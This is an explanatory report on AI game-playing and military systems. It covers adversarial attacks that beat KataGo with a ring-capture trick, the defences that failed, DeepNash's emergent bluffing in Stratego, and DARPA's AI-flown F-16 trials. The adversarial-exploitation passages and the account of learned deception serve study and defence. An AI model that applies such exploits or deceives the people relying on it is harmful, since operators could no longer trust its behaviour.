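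The first attacker they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. But passing is sometimes the right move in Go, and another attacker learned to set up positions where the rule forced KataGo to make a ruinous move instead.

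They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo did.

### How the encirclement works

In a typical game, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a few stones in one part of the board and lets KataGo surround them. They look dead.
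2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker closes the last gaps and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

Wang and colleagues' Go expert analysed one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began the ring at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74, and KataGo could have saved its stones at any point until move 189. A player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. Across many games, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

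Wu suggested that such networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that goes wrong when the group loops back on itself. These rings are normally rare, so self-play would have given KataGo little practice with them. When the researchers changed a single stone to break a ring without affecting who was winning, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, which supported Wu's explanation.

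More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

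If each side plays black half the time, the attacker would win half its games under perfect play. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5.

### Why the attacker was a weak player

A player who beats KataGo 97.3 per cent of the time should have an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which would make it by far the strongest Go player in history. Wang and colleagues put their attacker, which wins that often, on a public server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, himself a novice, also beat it.

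The attacker was weak at Go because its training rewarded only beating KataGo. It opened badly and gave away much of the board, which a decent human player would punish but KataGo did not. Letting it search beyond 600 visits didn't improve its results. The researchers took its poor play as evidence that they had found a flaw specific to KataGo, since a program that won by being better at Go would also have beaten the novices.

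People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

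Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a much harder time against KataGo in a three-game match in July 2026. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening that filled up much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by four and a half points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by eleven and a half points. Pelrine had beaten KataGo earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it.

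The two results aren't exactly comparable, because they involved different versions of KataGo under different conditions. Still, the best player in the world needed a head start to beat KataGo by playing well, while a weaker player could give KataGo a far larger head start and win with a trick.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the encirclement was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different encirclement.

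Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more of their own.

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-picked ring positions | Never lost | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Nearly always won | Lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits |
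| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits | Lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits |

The first row describes a network from May 2024, which had trained for well over a year on positions from earlier attacks. Its December 2023 predecessor also lost to a trick that involved no ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can recapture one, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

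In the second defence, each round trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final network had trained against many kinds of ring. A person would find them all similar and equally easy to handle, but the network's skill at one kind did not carry over reliably to the next. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker without access to the intermediate versions. It used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so the defence had some effect.

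For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The weakness remained, though the change should have removed it if patch-by-patch processing were the cause. That leaves self-play training as a likely cause, or possibly deep learning in general.

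In all three cases, defending against an attack that stayed the same took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The defenders still lost, because the attacker adapted last and needed to find only one more variation.

### Where the weakness stands now

The newest network with published attack results appears to be the one from May 2024. KataGo's website now lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says that KataGo has released networks based on transformers. The 2026 networks may resist the attack better, since they are stronger and were trained on more practice positions. Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, but their own transformer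 lost, and every earlier claim of a repair held only until somebody trained a new attacker. Until somebody trains one against the 2026 networks, it's reasonable to assume that some form of the weakness remains.

Ratings can't rule out such a weakness. According to the same website, its Elo figures might be mildly inflated because its networks play only one another. It uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but if they all misjudge rings, their games won't expose the mistake.

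### From Go to war

The attacker played a million games against an exact copy of its target. A rival usually has no copy of a secret weapon, which strongly favours the weapon's owner. Secrecy doesn't protect the weapon completely, though, because similar training can produce similar flaws. Without further practice, the attacker trained on KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. Those rates, about 6 and 3.5 per cent, are high compared with those of the best human players, who almost never beat these programs. A rival with 20 cheap decoys and the same odds on each would have a 50 to 70 per cent chance of at least one success. A rival who had to risk a piloted aircraft each time would probably not try. Pelrine did far better than the attacking program because he understood the trick and could adjust it. Military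 officers could presumably do the same if they had a captured drone or commercial software similar to the weapon's.

Secrecy also makes weaknesses harder for the owner to find, because a classified system gets far less outside scrutiny. Even KataGo, which was public and used by many enthusiasts and professionals, was out for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited either weakness. But the owner has a copy of its own weapon, so it can train attackers against it before a rival does. A successful attacker would prove that a weakness exists in the simulator, but an unsuccessful one would prove much less, because the next might succeed.

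War offers far more possible moves than Go, where the attacker can only place a stone or pass. An enemy can use decoys, paint, smoke, jamming or civilian traffic, and each can create situations that the AI's training never covered, which mostly hurts the AI's owner. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives some evidence from much smaller games, in which an attacker could remove some of a trained player's actions, much as jamming might take away a drone's radio link. In versions of a simple poker game, choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Extra training did not help the victims recover. Even the largest of these games is tiny next to Go, let alone a war, so this gap may not keep growing. A larger range of moves also gives the attacker more to search through, and most odd tactics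 will achieve nothing.

The lack of fixed rules in war can also help the system's owner as well as an attacker. Go has a clear winner, so the attacker's training always had a correct score to learn from. A military rival would have to build a simulator of a war and guess how the enemy's system behaves in it, and a trick that works only in the simulator could get the rival's own soldiers killed. The owner can also withdraw the weapon or let a person overrule it, which no Go player can do. Almost any Go player watching KataGo could have spotted the danger from the ring, which took more than 100 moves to close. But the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a supervisor would have little chance to notice a trick that works within seconds.

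Updates should help the owner too. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed policy, whereas a rival would face a changing one if an army retrained its drones every month. But the history of KataGo's repairs suggests that updates help only until the rival adjusts. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a more recent example from cyber security, some AI agents attacked software while others tried to repair it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. These rounds were not independent tests, because they belonged to continuing contests. The attacker could also read each repair, whereas a rival facing an updated drone would not normally see what had changed and might need many failed attempts to find out.

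Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some programs for poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, use training methods designed specifically to produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A defence ministry could ask a supplier whether it used such a method, and how the resulting program performed against an opponent trained to exploit it.

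Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued in 2021, as one part of a larger argument, that feints may have no effect on a system whose logic an adversary cannot follow. KataGo's defeat counts against this part. The feint that beat it worked in most games and against several other programs, and the attacker found it by trial and error, without a theory of why it worked. But a general would not think of this feint from experience with people, because it wouldn't fool a person.

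## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Most beginners can see what KataGo does wrong when it lets a ring of its stones die, but it can be much harder to see why such programs play well. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against one of Lee's to reduce his territory. ITPro reports that people at first thought the program had made a mistake, and that Lee took 15 minutes to work out a reply. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but its value became clear only many moves later.

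Experts now use the move as a standard example of machine creativity. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, still called it creative ten years later. Unlike Lee at the board, they know who won. Lee had also misjudged the program's strength. In *8 years later*, he recalls expecting "an easy victory". According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), professionals now train to copy AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the thinking behind them.

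Recognising a good move after seeing where it led is one kind of understanding. Predicting the next move is harder, because the observer has to commit before seeing the result. Knowing whether the overall plan is to attack or defend is a separate matter again. A border guard might correctly predict that a drone will turn north at the river without knowing whether it is patrolling or preparing a raid. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise separate tests of whether people can predict an agent's next action from tests of whether they can identify its goal. (An agent here is a program that acts in a game or other environment.)

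### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

The most ambitious attempt to teach people a superhuman program's ideas used chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published the work in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, after releasing a preprint in 2023.

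When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network turns the board into thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, represented by a vector *v*. Multiplying *v* by the activations gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

AlphaZero's search supplied the examples. In each position the researchers took the line of play that the program preferred and an inferior line that it had considered and rejected. If the program preferred a line because it increased some concept, the concept's score should be higher along that line. They therefore looked for the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that

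*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ are those along the inferior one, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. (A *v* of all zeros satisfies this trivially and is no use.) Keeping that sum small sets most entries to zero and strips out irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

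This produces many vectors, and most are familiar or useless. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

1. **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
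2. **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Out of 1,000 candidate concepts, about 17 would survive both filters.

One of the surviving concepts shows that a strong player might miss such a plan because it includes a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one position the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move weakens the king's defences, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was.

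### What the grandmasters learned

All four players held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. While studying, they got no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

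| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, but after studying AlphaZero's solutions, some of the best players in the world still missed its move in more than half of the new positions. One called the puzzles "very complicated".

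With so few players and puzzles, chance could explain much of the improvement. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If studying made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for gains and losses like these.

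The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer to these puzzles was usually something odd, which would help them with any concept. The researchers mention this possibility, though they think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They ran a similar comparison on the student program, which learned less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept.

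Every concept in the test had already been taught successfully to a weaker program, so the results are little evidence of whether people could learn the large majority of concepts, which the filters removed. The researchers found it hard to describe what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

Other work on chess networks is mixed on how much people could hope to learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level and found that it encoded human concepts less accurately as the calculation proceeded. Accuracy for ideas such as control of the centre was up to 85 per cent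 in early layers and 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

### Predicting the next move

Soldiers who supervise a learned system won't be world champions at its task. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at an American university who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched a learned agent play a simple war game on a map with forts, tanks and towns. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas, and the participants predicted which it would choose.

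After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did, along with any explanation assigned to their group. One group saw maps highlighting the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's calculations. Another saw bars showing the agent's estimate of the points each option would gain or lose. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

People who saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who saw neither. But no kind of explanation consistently improved predictions, and nobody got noticeably better with practice. When the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In another case, 77 per cent failed to predict that it would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend.

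Explanations sometimes made people do worse. In three of the 14 decisions, the group given both kinds of explanation did worst and the group given neither did best. Some people given both kinds tried to use everything they had seen, while those given neither could apply a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, against ten for the other three groups combined, even though they had eight minutes for most decisions.

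The explanations did help people find a flaw. The agent had learned to expect penalties for hitting friendly forces even when it attacked enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Finding such a flaw before deployment would be valuable to an engineer, even if it didn't help an operator guess the next target.

More recent studies have had better results with prediction. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. Explanations written by a language model using the researchers' method multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by between 4 and 18, depending on the comparison. Someone who would otherwise be right 25 per cent of the time would be right 57 to 86 per cent of the time. These explanations did not differ significantly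 from ones written by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also reports that better explanations helped people predict which tasks a team of agents would do next.

The difference may be partly due to the participants' tasks. In the language-model study, they read an explanation of an agent's behaviour and immediately predicted that agent's next action. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to work out a general rule from earlier decisions and apply it to a new situation, which is closer to what a soldier would have to do when a drone encounters something unfamiliar.

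### Hunting or surviving?

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people recruited online could identify an agent's overall plan. The agents played the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player hunt the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating pills and hunting ghosts, one for surviving, and one for dying quickly. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals it had.

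| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the video let people identify every goal clearly more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the maps, people most often said that the hunting agent was trying to survive and that the surviving agent was hunting. Eating an energy pill can serve either plan, because a surviving agent may eat one for protection. The same problem is familiar in military affairs, where moving an air-defence battery forward may protect a city or prepare for an invasion.

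People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Those who said they were very confident after reading a description of the next action did worse than chance. This makes it hard to interpret studies that rely on opinions, such as Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, where experts found a new tool useful for inspecting high-level strategies in a war game. The experts may have been right, but participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study tended to think they understood more than they did.

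The Ms. Pac-Man participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some found the explanations confusing. An intelligence analyst with a month of recordings should do better, especially since the most successful explanation was a video of what the agent did. But none of the four agents had anything to gain by hiding its goal.

### DeepNash's bluffs

Stratego is mostly about concealment. Each player has 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks, and the higher one usually wins. The weakest movable piece, the Spy, can capture the strongest, the 10, if the Spy attacks first.

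Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash entirely by self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players online, which put it third on the site's rankings. Its games included two opposite kinds of bluff:

- DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unknown piece, as if the piece were its 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture it. The piece was a Scout, a mere 2, and the Spy was lost.
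- DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

The researchers use words such as "bluffing" because people would naturally describe these moves that way. Nobody programmed DeepNash to deceive, and it has no explicit model of its opponent's beliefs. It was trained through self-play, which rewarded winning, and hiding information helps a player win games of this kind.

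DeepNash is trained towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In games with hidden information, this generally requires choosing some moves at random, with the right probabilities, because a player who always bluffed or always chased with strong pieces would be easy to read. In one position from its matches, DeepNash could have played any of three moves. It can also set up its pieces in billions of ways, and it occasionally leaves its flag without the usual protection.

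Suppose, as a military example, that an advancing force sometimes attacks and sometimes feints. The defender loses 1 point by sending reserves against a feint and 4 points by ignoring a real attack. If a fraction *q* of advances are real, the defender loses an average of 1 − *q* points by sending reserves and 4*q* by holding them back. These averages are equal when *q* = 1/5, or four feints for every real attack. At that ratio, the defender cannot do better by choosing one response over the other, even knowing the exact ratio.

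So a rival could know a system's full strategy and still not know whether this particular advance is an attack. More recordings or a better explanation of the policy would not help, because the attack and the feint look the same from outside until it is too late. The owner is better placed because it can see its own pieces. It would know that the piece chasing the 8 was a Scout, but it would still have to work out the purpose of the chase.

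### Should commanders follow advice they can't understand?

Owners face a different problem when the system advises them instead of acting. *Alien Oracles* (2025), by Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Army officer Dustin Blair, argues that commanders will increasingly get advice from AI that is sound but baffling. It compares their position to General Sherman's in 1863, when he thought Grant's plan to abandon his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear would end in defeat, but Grant took the city.

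They note that AI can find strategies people would not, as AlphaGo did with move 37, and claim that the more creative a recommendation is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. Asking for an explanation won't solve this, because the system may produce a comforting story that has little to do with its actual calculation, and nobody will have time to check. Commanders must therefore either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

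The grandmasters' results suggest that this limit is not fixed. They partly learned some of AlphaZero's strangest ideas from examples, without any explanation in words. But they were the best players in the world, they spent a long time on each puzzle, and they were not in combat. This is a reason to have officers study a system's recommendations in peacetime rather than rely on it for explanations in a crisis.

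A more serious difficulty is that commanders won't know in advance which baffling advice is sound. Move 37 became famous because it worked. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time and its advice baffles the staff 10 per cent of the time. If the staff find all its mistakes baffling, half of the baffling advice is wrong. The system's confidence may not help, as KataGo's losses to the encirclement showed. Go professionals can copy moves they don't understand because they can test them over many games. Sherman knew Grant and trusted him. No commander will have a comparable record for a system's advice on how to fight a major war.

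Hill and Blair accept that trust has to come from results. They propose a check borrowed from artillery, where crews calculate firing data independently and compare the answers. Several separately developed AI systems would analyse the same problem, and their recommendation would go to the commander if they agreed. People would investigate any disagreement.

Such agreement is much weaker evidence if the systems share a weakness, as the two Patriot batteries and several Go programs apparently did. Disagreement can also mislead, because two copies of a program like DeepNash could recommend different moves in the same position without either being wrong. The check would also work worst for the advice that Hill and Blair most want commanders to be able to use. If one system proposed something like Grant's march on Vicksburg and the others didn't, the plan would go to human reviewers, who would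 understand it no better than Sherman did.

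## AI pilots in fighter aircraft

A pilot whose aircraft is flying itself may have only a second or two to decide whether a strange turn is clever or a mistake, whereas a commander can spend a day studying a baffling plan. Since 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, has been developing software to fly fighters in close combat. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme took this software from a simulator to a real F-16 in less than three years, and also tried to measure how much pilots trusted it.

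### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, and gave them less than a year to produce programs that could win a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the practice opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the best had learned by self-play. Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who watched the early rounds, thought the programs did very well against opponents that were predictable or behaved like the ones they had trained against, but otherwise struggled (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA's Simulated Drone Dogfights*).

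The final lasted three days in August 2020. The programs first fought the laboratory's opponents and then one another, and the top four went into a knockout. Falco, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4 in the last round. It then faced "Banger", an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five of their fights, which started from neutral positions.

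Falco usually won at the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other, by turning in hard and attacking from the front. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger survived longer in each round but never hit Falco. The match lasted ten minutes.

### Conditions in the simulator

The simulated aircraft had no real gun. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's program, give the rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from its nose. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

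(3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500.

A hit at 500 feet therefore did five times as much damage as one at 2,500 feet. The cone was only about 105 feet across at its far end, so precise aim mattered. But the damage was instant, so neither side had to allow for a shell's flight time.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists further caveats, and they don't all favour the program.

| Condition | Whom it helped | Would it apply in a real fight? |
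|---|---|---|
| Falco received the exact position and movement of both aircraft | Falco | No, because sensors make errors and can lose a target |
| The "gun" hit instantly | Probably Falco, which aimed better | No |
| Nobody enforced the training rules against passing within 500 feet or firing at more than 135 degrees | Falco | Partly, because the rules lapse in war but a pilot's habits may not |
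| Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the force of hard turns | Banger | No, because those forces wear a pilot down |
| Banger could learn between fights and Falco could not | Banger | It depends on how often engineers update the software |

The laboratory tried to give Banger the same information as Falco through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it off a display while flying. Both sides routinely broke the training rules. Banger said afterwards that he was not comfortable flying into a position where he might collide with something, and that Falco exploited this. Air forces teach such rules to keep pilots alive in peacetime, so software without the same habits might also have an advantage in war, outside the simulator. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a risky shot at an enemy.

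The 5–0 score is also consistent with a wide range of strengths. If the fights were independent, a program that won 55 per cent of them would sweep a five-fight match about one time in 20, and one that won 90 per cent would do so 59 per cent of the time. So Falco was very probably better than Banger under these rules, but five fights can't establish by how much. Lockheed Martin's program, which had lost heavily to Falco, also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so two programs of quite different strength had the same record against people.

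The match also gave little evidence of how exploitable the AI was, because Banger had only five attempts. The program that learned to beat KataGo practised for about a million games. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, as saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment".

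### Into the air

ACE next used a real aircraft, the X-62A (also called VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. ACE had planned to fly small drones first but skipped them. In December 2022, AI programs from three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator's results.

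Before flight, the team had to check that the software would keep within the aircraft's limits, avoid hitting the ground or another aircraft, obey combat training rules, and fire only in permitted zones with a clear line of fire. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes an official update saying that the team developed new ways to train and test for this "in advance of formal verification methods". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every situation it could meet. Without such a proof, engineers can only test a sample of situations and hope that the software behaves similarly in the rest.

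Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Some of these lines presumably belonged to the software around the learned policies, so the figure doesn't show how much the policies themselves changed.

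In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs, and they could disengage the software at any time. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a safety pilot can stop software that drifts slowly towards trouble but hardly has time to notice and correct a wrong turn in a nose-to-nose pass. Safety must therefore have depended largely on the distances the team chose beforehand.

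### What an outsider can infer

The Air Force and DARPA publicised the speeds and distances but not the result. DefenseScoop asked whether the AI had beaten the human pilot but had not received an answer by the time it published. The Washington Times (2024) also reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force's research laboratory said who had won.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had come closer to an answer in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It isn't clear from his remarks whether he meant simulated fights, the September flights, or both. The structure of the test also matters, because a test can give either side exact information, a favourable starting position or an opponent who follows a script.

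Falco's 5–0 win over Banger doesn't show how well the programs in the X-62A could fight, because they worked under different rules. The Washington Times notes that Falco, which flew in a simulator, had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The X-62A's programs had been, which probably ruled out many of the close head-on attacks that Falco used to beat Banger. They may have been weaker than Falco for that reason, or stronger because they had three more years of development.

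Reaction time can't be the whole explanation for the AI's advantage, although Kendall cited it, saying that a very good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond. Heron's lead developer said Falco issued commands only about ten times a second, while many of its competitors seemed to issue 50. He credited its wins over Lockheed Martin to smoother control, which kept the opponent inside the narrow cone for longer. A rival that responded to Kendall's remark by seeking faster computers might be working on the wrong problem.

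The public record supports a fairly firm conclusion about safety but only a vague one about strength. Learned software could fly an F-16 through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without its safety pilots having to intervene. Outsiders can't tell how often it would beat a pilot who was free to fight as he liked.

### Real sensors, ordinary jets and crewless aircraft

Flights continued after 2023. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes Kendall sitting in the aircraft while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The ride showed his trust in the software but added little evidence of how well it fights.

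*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the X-62A still lacked. The aircraft had no real-world sensors, had flown only air-to-air missions, and had not flown in contested environments or against uncooperative opponents. Engineers have since partly addressed the lack of sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat, and AI software used its data to steer towards a live target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) identifies the target as a T-38 jet.

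An intercept is easier than a dogfight because the aircraft only has to reach a position from which it could attack. Even if those 27 intercepts were the only attempts, software that failed one time in ten would complete 27 in a row about 6 per cent of the time. To a rival, the number of intercepts matters less than how hard the T-38 manoeuvred to escape. D'Urso (2026) points out in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the news was four months old when it appeared. The software may have changed by then.

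AI pilots are also being tested on more dangerous missions and in more ordinary aircraft. Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that one of its programs had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The Air Force has converted several F-16s, and DARPA plans to use them to test AI in multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. James Valpiani, the general who managed the work, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

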